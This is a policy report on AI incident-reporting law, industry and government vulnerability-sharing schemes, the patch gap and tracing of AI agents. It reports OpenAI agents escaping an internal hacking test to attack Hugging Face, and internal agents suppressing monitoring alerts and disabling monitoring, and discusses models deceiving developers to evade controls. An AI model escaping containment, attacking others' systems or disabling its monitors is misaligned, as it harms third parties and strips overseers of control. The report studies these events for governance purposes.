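1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

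Only the rule on deception can cover an event that caused no injury or damage, so the law requires developers to report very few near misses. If a model helped an amateur try to make a pathogen, but the attempt failed because a supplier refused the order, the developer would not have to report it.

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million also applies when large developers fail to report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face that penalty.

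The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Because the definition includes rights, a leak of private health records could qualify even if nobody is physically harmed. Wei and Heim consider the definition somewhat ambiguous, and the carmakers' example suggests how companies might exploit the ambiguity.

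US federal law has no general requirement to report dangerous behaviour by AI. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026 lists the laws that might apply indirectly. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the test exposed no data, harmed no consumers and didn't affect investors. One senator's bill would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

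### Who may read the reports

In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Its form must ask why the incident qualifies under the law, and a victim may not know. When Hugging Face announced the attack, for example, OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own models.

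The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised totals. There are so few frontier developers that the office may struggle to give specifics without revealing which company is involved.

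Secrecy is reasonable for an unrepaired weakness that others could exploit. But SB 53 does not list other developers as recipients of this information, so a company whose models have the same weakness may not hear about it unless the firms share threat information. The law's reporting rules also do not require a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model. Some victims depend on being told, as the Australian government did, although Hugging Face already knew it had a problem.

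### Testing the July attack against California's definition

The definition of a frontier model covers any model trained with enough computing power, including models a company hasn't released. The fact that one of the models was internal therefore didn't exempt OpenAI from reporting. It is harder to say whether the attack was a critical safety incident.

The rule on weights doesn't apply to this incident. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Even if they had stolen a frontier model's weights, the rule would have applied only if the theft had resulted in death or injury.

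The agents' conduct comes closer to the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. But the definition only covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face reported no impact on its other customer-facing models, datasets or services. The more natural reading of the law is that the catastrophe itself has to happen, though a lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises as soon as a dangerous model escapes, and that any resulting harm then counts.

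The rule on loss of control does not apply either, because it requires a death or injury and there was none, even though OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Some experts dislike the phrase, including Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute. Common Dreams quoted her as saying that people who talk about "loss of human control" confuse autonomy with badly designed rewards on a task that OpenAI had set. Her objection matters for understanding the cause, but it does not affect whether the rule applies.

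Deception is the only plausible ground. The attack happened during an evaluation designed to measure hacking skill, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI, so the law's exception for tests probably doesn't apply. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), which supports the view that it revealed an increased catastrophic risk. It's unclear whether the agents deceived anyone at OpenAI. Leaving a test environment without permission isn't necessarily deceptive, and a court would want evidence that the agents hid their actions from the company's monitoring.

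OpenAI could therefore have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report. If the law did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. OpenAI had already made the incident public by 23 July, but a statement to the press does not replace a report to the state.

Another OpenAI disclosure fits the law better. According to the Associated Press, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. To fall under the law, the episode would then only need to have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

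Under the enacted text, a major cyberattack by a model can fall outside the law if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion. This may surprise people who followed the bill, because a California State Senate press release gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report.

### OpenAI's call for a wider law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

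The proposal addresses the step at which the July case was nearly missed. A duty to monitor can reveal incidents that a duty to report alone would miss, and the proposal's use of the word "could" would include near misses. It still might not cover an agent that damaged a hospital's computers without reading anything confidential. It also might not cover an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring, unless the rules on internal security did.

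OpenAI obviously had some self-interest in a law, since it was under investigation and had already promised more monitoring, and a law would impose the cost of monitoring on its rivals too. But the law would also bind OpenAI after public attention had moved on, unlike a voluntary promise.

### Liability and candour

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much broader than SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of making misleading statements about safety. No court has ruled on the allegations.

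OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out deserves some sympathy. After July the company published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. In September it disclosed six more cases of behaviour that CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes as concerning. In the case against OpenAI, Bonta then cited its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could easily conclude that publishing less is safer. The experts at The Future Society's meeting had warned of this effect a year earlier.

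But OpenAI had been slow to disclose incidents voluntarily. It announced its part in the July attack only after the victim had gone public, and the Australian government didn't hear about the Medicare portal for 84 days. If California's figures are right, the company had kept about two-thirds of its known incidents from the public. By August, 15 states had joined a coalition to demand more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute had argued in July that governments couldn't rely on companies to volunteer useful safety information.

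The threatened penalties look too small to explain much of a company's silence about incidents. California wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for one failure to report under SB 53. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. Reputational damage and court orders that slow down research may worry the company more than the penalties or the lost profits.

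Liability probably deters reporting most when only the company can see the event. If an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim may have evidence, so a company that hides the intrusion risks a worse scandal later. When an agent tries and fails to disable its developer's monitoring, the only evidence may be in the developer's own records. The developer is then safer staying silent, though the lost information may be just as valuable. This is a good reason to require companies to report intrusions into other people's systems, with penalties for concealment, and to give reports of near misses inside the company protections like those in aviation.

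A law could protect near-miss reports without excusing the underlying conduct. It could bar the state from using a promptly filed report as evidence, but still let it sue over harm that it proves from other sources. California protects these reports only partially. The Office of Emergency Services receives them and keeps them from the public, but SB 53 also lets the attorney general pass them on, which implies that he can read them. An engineer deciding whether to describe a near miss would have to consider that the attorney general, who sued OpenAI, might see her account.

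## Sharing threats and vulnerabilities within trusted groups

California's reporting law requires developers to report incidents to officials, but not to warn rivals whose models have the same weakness. Companies and governments have set up trusted groups to pass on such warnings. Members hear about a danger first, and the public hears later or never. Limiting disclosure in this way is the usual answer to the objection that disclosure helps attackers, because the warning reaches only defenders, at least for a while. It works if members fix the problem before an attacker finds it independently or someone leaks it.

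### From finding to repair

The most established form of restricted sharing is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which software researchers have practised for decades. It normally goes like this:

1. A researcher or an AI model finds a possible flaw.
2. Someone reproduces it, to rule out a false alarm, and judges how much damage an attacker could do with it.
3. The finder sends a private report to the software's maker or, for open-source software, to the maintainers.
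4. The maker writes and tests a patch.
5. The maker releases the patch, usually with a public advisory.
6. Users install the patch.
7. The finder publishes the technical details.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention for when someone who finds a flaw should publish its details: 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. If someone finds a flaw on 1 March and the maker releases a patch on 15 March, the details come out around 29 April. If there is still no patch by 30 May, when the 90 days end, the finder has to choose between publishing a flaw that users can't repair and letting the maker ignore the deadline.

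The process needs some changes for AI models. Users have no patch to install when a model runs on its developer's computers, but someone who finds a jailbreak may need to warn several developers instead of one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies launched in 2023, gives its members a way to warn each other. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

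- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data;
- threats to models, such as who is trying to break into them and how;
- dangerous abilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

Suppose one member finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a pathogen. That member can send the prompt to the others, who can test their own models and adjust their filters before the prompt spreads. The Forum had already tried something similar informally, alerting researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

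Under the agreement, members may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. For example, a company may use a rival's report to fix its own model, but not to make its product more attractive.

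Much less is known about the results. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on questions that could serve either research or an attack. But the report didn't say how many items members had shared, who had shared them or which faults had been fixed as a result. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already noted that few details were public.

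The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret. It could still publish the number of warnings, the typical time from warning to fix, and how many members acted on each warning. These figures wouldn't help an attacker much. Until it publishes them, the only support for the claim of success is the word of an industry body that would like voluntary sharing to look effective.

Membership is also narrow. In May 2026 the six companies taking part were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers of open-weight models did not take part, so a jailbreak that all six had blocked might still work on their models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

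### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, handles flaws that AI models have discovered in ordinary software. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and it opened in mid-July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

Reports arrive through VINCE, a website run by Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT/CC has long passed reports of flaws to vendors. Anyone can submit a report, anonymously if they wish, according to the law firm Steptoe. Gold Eagle then checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicates. Without this step, if five banks scanned the same open-source code with the same model, its maintainers might receive five reports of one flaw. Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws matter most and work on repairs. The clearinghouse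 sends information about these repairs to software makers, government agencies and the operators of essential services.

When Gold Eagle opened, it was already receiving and validating reports. Officials were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reported that the White House declined to name the companies involved.

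A month after the launch, experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive had mixed expectations. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, saw value in a body that checks findings before they reach maintainers and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also pointed out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. Other researchers will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers.

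Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding firm Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well. Similar projects include IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, saw a more specific role for government in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. This seems right, since officials know more than software companies about which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and an operator that can't patch an old industrial system may need advice on protecting it some other way.

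Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped. The useful figures would be how long it takes for a serious flaw to get a patch, how long operators take to install it, and whether either time is shorter than for flaws that never pass through the clearinghouse. Counting the reports received would reveal little about whether the programme had helped.

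### ISACs and national AI institutes

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in one industry exchange information on threats. Banks and hospitals have had them for years. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security.

An AI ISAC could include the banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI models as well as the companies that make them. A bank might notice criminals manipulating its customer-service agent before the model's developer does, and other banks would want to know. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. The group ranked trusted systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies.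 It ranked them sixth for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because they are slow to build. These rankings reflect informed opinion, but nobody has yet tested whether a sharing body for AI prevents attacks. Some of the researchers also work for companies that sell AI security services, though the paper discloses this and had independent reviewers.

Government institutes that test AI models could share what they learn with their counterparts abroad. At the first meeting of an international network of these institutes, in 2024, the members agreed to exchange research, test results and tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed how the British and American institutes might interpret this:

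| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and for judging risk | Test results after a model's release | Test results before release |
| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of abilities and risks | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies; model weights |

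She reasons that a test for dangerous abilities often includes the best known method of bringing them out, so a leaked test could teach an attacker how to misuse the model. The institutes also depend on companies' goodwill for early access, and could lose that goodwill by passing on commercial secrets.

These are sensible precautions, but the last column contains the information other governments need most urgently. If the British institute finds before release that a model can break into power stations, a country that has to wait for the release learns of the danger at the same time as the attackers. Thurnherr allows for sharing such findings with a few trusted allies, which would still leave most countries uninformed. Her paper is a proposal, so it can't show how much the institutes have exchanged.

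### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the largest published trial of telling defenders first. It announced that it would not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software.

In just over a month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check the overall total, because Anthropic is withholding most of the details until users have installed the patches. Mozilla's result is more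 persuasive because Mozilla also fixed the flaws it found.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical, show how many cases dropped out on the way to a repair:

| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
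| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went straight to maintainers who had asked for them, without being checked first. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the 90-day period had only just begun, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and open-source maintainers already had too much to do.

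Five more months of data make the first reason less convincing. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), the company had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities by 22 May and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these may have been patched without an announcement, but probably not most.

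Choosing partners such as Cloudflare and Mozilla made sense because a repair by either one protects everyone who uses its products. But an organisation that depends on its own old or unusual software gains little from repairs to Firefox. Tech Brew (2026) reported that CISA, whose job is to help protect such organisations, didn't have Mythos in April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, but they had to meet security requirements that might be difficult for a small water company.

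A group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the first day of its restricted release, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had stolen from another company, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. A hostile government that gained access in the same way would have had no reason to tell a journalist about it.

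The exclusive period was short. In June Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had predicted that other companies would soon build models as capable as Mythos. Early access gave the large partners time to fix a good deal of important software, but most open-source projects received a list of faults with too little time to work through it.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time it takes, once people learn of a flaw, for maintainers to release a patch and for affected users to install it. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched, which were the great majority, so the true wait is longer.

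Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant reported that attacks began an average of seven days before a patch was available. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and many flaws are never attacked.

Both findings weaken the case for the usual 90 days of secrecy before a patch and 45 days after it. Secrecy before the patch protects users only from attackers who haven't found the flaw themselves. The 45 days after the patch are supposed to give users time to update, but attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, and AI helps them exploit it sooner. A hospital that installs updates once a month could be exposed for weeks while the finder still keeps the details private.

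Shorter deadlines would put pressure on software makers, but would also expose users whenever a maker missed one. Installing updates faster doesn't expose users this way, but a hasty update can break a hospital's systems, so someone has to test it first. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings and requiring more than a password to log in. If attackers are already using a flaw, an early public warning may do more good than secrecy, since users can at least switch off the affected feature.

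### When AI finds ten times as many flaws

A simple example shows what happens when finding flaws gets easier and repairing them doesn't. Suppose the maintainers of an open-source project receive 10 reports a month and can repair 12. They have no backlog. Then people start scanning the code with AI and send them 100 reports a month, while the maintainers can still repair only 12. The first table row shows the old situation, and the others show the position six months after the change:

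| | Flaws to repair | Repaired | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Ten times as many reports | 600 | 72 | 528 |
| With 40% removed as duplicates or false alarms | 360 | 72 | 288 |
| With twice the repair capacity | 600 | 144 | 456 |
| With both | 360 | 144 | 216 |

At 12 repairs a month, the maintainers would need 44 months to clear a backlog of 528 reports, even if nobody sent another. By the end of the sixth month, the 300 reports from the first three months would all have reached the 90-day deadline. If the maintainers had worked through them in the order they arrived, they would have repaired 72, leaving 228 flaws that the finders were due to publish without a patch.

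In this example, a clearinghouse that removes duplicates would nearly halve the backlog, which is better than doubling the number of people who write patches would do. Even with both, the maintainers would still be behind.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has called for "ruthless prioritization", according to Mondaq, but even maintainers who repair the worst flaws first may have too many serious ones to fix. Mythos Preview rated 27% of its open-source findings as high or critical. At that rate, 162 of the 600 reports would be rated that severe. The human reviewers downgraded or rejected over a third of the serious findings they checked. If they did the same with these 162, about 100 would remain, more than the 72 the maintainers could repair.

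The real figures follow a similar pattern. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 open-source flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. Companies that own the code they scan patch flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using a less capable model. They could assign paid staff to the work and didn't have to report flaws privately to a stranger and wait for a reply.

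### The strain on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, like the exhausted programmer who handed control of XZ Utils to an attacker. Before Mythos, they were already dealing with a flood of poor reports written with AI. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Slowing down is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of them independently, and worries that attackers will too. If so, others may already know about a flaw that Anthropic holds back for a maintainer's sake. This also weakens Rescorla's old argument that obscure flaws are best left alone, which assumed that attackers were unlikely to find them.

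Maintainers need help with repairs more than further reports. A good report now comes with a proposed patch and a test showing that it works, though the maintainer still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything or introduce a new flaw. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort and process reports. According to the Atlantic Council, open-source projects and the companies that support them are shifting effort away from finding flaws.

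Thousands of companies build products on open-source code and would benefit from a repair, but each can free-ride by waiting for someone else to pay for it. AI companies have a stronger obligation than most to contribute, because they rely on the same code and their models have added to the maintainers' work.

Free-riding also threatens sharing between AI developers. A company gains from reading its rivals' warnings and risks embarrassment by admitting its own weaknesses, so it may prefer to receive more than it gives. Six members who meet regularly can probably tell who contributes nothing. Spotting free-riders will be harder if the Forum admits many more companies. The Forum also publishes no record of contributions, so outsiders can't put pressure on companies that hold back.

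### Antitrust law and legal protection

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict what they produce. Sharing a jailbreak does none of these, but companies that agreed to delay releasing a dangerous model until they had all fixed a weakness would be temporarily restricting output. Sharing details of an unreleased model's abilities could also reveal commercial plans. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop useful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what AI companies could lawfully do together for safety.

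The Frontier Model Forum's narrow categories and permitted uses are partly a response to this problem. They make sharing safer for companies but also limit it, and lawyers may advise companies to withhold anything that doesn't clearly fit. Clear guidance would help, provided it didn't give the largest developers an excuse to coordinate on prices or keep out competitors.

In cybersecurity, much of the legal protection for sharing comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies share signs of an attack and ways to defend against it with each other and the government. It protects them from certain lawsuits, gives them an antitrust exemption, and keeps the commercial information they give the government confidential. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a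 Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks.

Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security sent companies 12 million threat indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). These are mostly small technical details, such as the address of a computer that sends malicious messages. The total doesn't show how many were new or useful, or how many attacks they prevented.

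The Act's protections have become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing them for only a few months. They lapsed at the end of September 2025 and again early in 2026, before Congress restored them until 30 September. A further extension, approved in September 2026, runs until 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend them to 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support it. But the Senate had not begun to debate its version by early November.

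Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal of the Act because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating a bill to fund the government into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Earlier funding bills have included short extensions of the Act, so this one might too.

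A lapse would affect Gold Eagle, which officials say depends on the Act. Companies could still take part under confidentiality agreements, but these don't stop outsiders from suing. Congress made the February renewal retroactive, but a careful lawyer wouldn't advise a client to share information in the hope that it would do so again.

The Act probably covers only part of what AI developers need to share. A stolen password or a method of breaking into a model fits its terms well. Evidence that a model can help design a pathogen, which the Forum's agreement covers, isn't obviously a sign of a cyberattack.

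### Leaks and central stores

Each new member of a group makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 organisations had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking a secret in a given month, independently of the others, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them would leak it that month. With 200 organisations, the chance would be 87%. A group therefore can't expand without limit and keep its secrets for long.

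A central store has the opposite weakness, since an attacker has to break into only one place. Moussouris called a large collection of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries" and asked why anyone would attack a thousand projects separately if VINCE held all their weaknesses. The danger grows with the backlog, because unpatched flaws remain useful to attackers. Gold Eagle could reduce this danger by deleting technical details after passing them on, or by keeping the most serious reports on separate systems.

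Leaks do less harm if repairs are quick. A group that usually fixes a flaw within two weeks can tolerate a leak three weeks after the flaw is shared, but a group that takes six months would still be vulnerable.

### CISA's place in the federal effort

Sharing also depends on whether companies trust the agency that receives their information. Congress gave CISA the job of warning organisations about vulnerabilities. Stamos complains that the Trump administration then cut the agency's staff, ended an important arrangement for working with industry and froze many of its partnerships. He would rebuild CISA instead of creating a new body under the Treasury. Moussouris agrees that the Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers and software makers that CISA and CERT/CC have built over the years.

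There is some case for the Treasury, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA says it helps run Gold Eagle, so it hasn't lost its role altogether. But a hospital or water company that has always dealt with CISA may not know whom to call.

The White House's new AI task force has renewed the dispute. CISA was missing from public discussions of the group, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with operators of essential services without the agency. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It adopted no new rule or protection, and the 2015 Act was due to expire in less than a month.

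## Tracing agents, models and software components

A bank warned about a rogue AI agent or a flawed program can act on the warning only if it can recognise the agent or tell that it runs the program, and often it can do neither. Website security and ordinary software already have tools for such tracing, and engineers are now adapting them to AI.

### Why victims can't tell whose agent it is

An AI agent takes actions, such as browsing websites or sending messages, with little human supervision. When an agent misbehaves on someone else's computers, no single party has all the evidence needed to trace it (Chocron, Gressel et al., *Who Owns This Agent?*, 2026). The victim sees the agent's requests, but not which company's model produced them or which customer gave the instructions. The company that hosts the model can link every call to a customer's account, but it can't see what the agent does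 elsewhere, so it doesn't know which of its many sessions to examine. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the company to contact.

Investigators can trace a single attack by combining records from websites, internet providers and banks, as they do with human hackers. Chocron and colleagues accept this, but expect the number of incidents to overwhelm investigators. One person can run many agents at once, and each inquiry needs help from several organisations.

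### Identifiers, logs and shutdown

Researchers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI described what a tracing system would need. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out the identifiers in more detail, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added ways to report and contain misbehaving agents. In the table, the operator is whoever runs the agent, usually a company that offers it to users.

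| | Agent identifier | Activity log | Reporting and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it records** | A unique code for one running agent, with links to its system card, past incidents and related agents | The agent's inputs and outputs, including its use of outside tools | What the agent did, to whom, and its identifier |
| **Who holds it** | The operator issues it, and each service the agent uses receives it | The operator, while each service keeps a record of its own dealings with the agent | The operator or a public authority |
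| **Who may read it** | Services, users and other agents; only officials see the user's name | Investigators with a strong reason; others see only totals | Whoever can investigate or stop the agent |
| **What happens if the operator doesn't cooperate** | The agent carries no identifier, or a stolen one | Only the services' partial records remain | Services can block the agent, but nobody shuts it down |

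An identifier refers to one running copy of an agent because copies can behave differently, for instance if an attacker has hijacked one of them. If a user's shopping agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums, each forum can block it, but it can carry on elsewhere. If the agent shows every forum the same identifier, the operator receives several complaints about one agent and can shut it down, even if the user hasn't noticed the problem.

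Links between identifiers would help when one agent creates others. A scammer might tell an agent to make thousands of phone calls, and the agent might hand the calls to sub-agents running on several companies' models. Police who traced one call could follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could often do this by tracing internet addresses, so in this case identifiers would mainly save time.

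An identifier could also carry a certificate, for example to show that an auditor had checked the agent for hijacking. Website privacy seals give reason for caution. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one researcher found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

Logs are in some ways easier to keep for agents than for people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically and in detail. If an agent empties a customer's account, the bank's log shows the transfers, while the operator's log may show whether the customer asked for them or a malicious web page planted the instruction. But some companies promise business customers not to log inputs or outputs, to protect trade secrets. The operator also has to store the log where the agent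 can't alter it, since OpenAI's own agents have disabled monitoring.

Stopping an agent depends most on other people's cooperation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that services could give agents an entrance separate from the one human customers use. If a malicious program began to spread between agents, a service could close that entrance and keep serving people. The paper also proposes letting agents report each other, since they may witness many incidents, though attackers could flood such a system with false reports. In 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* noted that no dedicated, secure system existed for reporting incidents comprehensively. California has since opened an official channel for the most serious incidents, but SB 53 does not give the officials who run it the power to switch off an agent.

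### Signed requests

An identifier is of little use if anyone can forge it, and could even lead investigators to an innocent user. Automated visitors to websites have traditionally announced themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, uses a signature instead. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how it works:

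1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key, and states when the signature expires and where to find the public key.
3. The website that receives the request fetches the public key and checks the signature.

If the check succeeds, the request came from someone who holds the private key. The website learns only which service sent it, such as ChatGPT's agent, not which copy of the agent or which user. A stolen key is also hard to cancel. The operator can remove the public key from its website, but other sites may accept the thief's signatures until they refresh their stored copies of the key.

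A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026. Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. Signing probably wouldn't have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had escaped from an internal test and weren't browsing for a customer.

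Agents are easier to identify inside an organisation that controls both them and the systems they use. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports on a draft in which NIST, the US standards agency, proposes that organisations give each agent its own identity instead of letting agents share login details. NIST also asks how organisations should withdraw an agent's access.

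### What developers of agents disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent in websites, manuals and other public documents, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They didn't test the agents, so a blank entry for a safeguard means they found nothing published about it, and the company may still have it.

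| What Staufer and colleagues found in public documents | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
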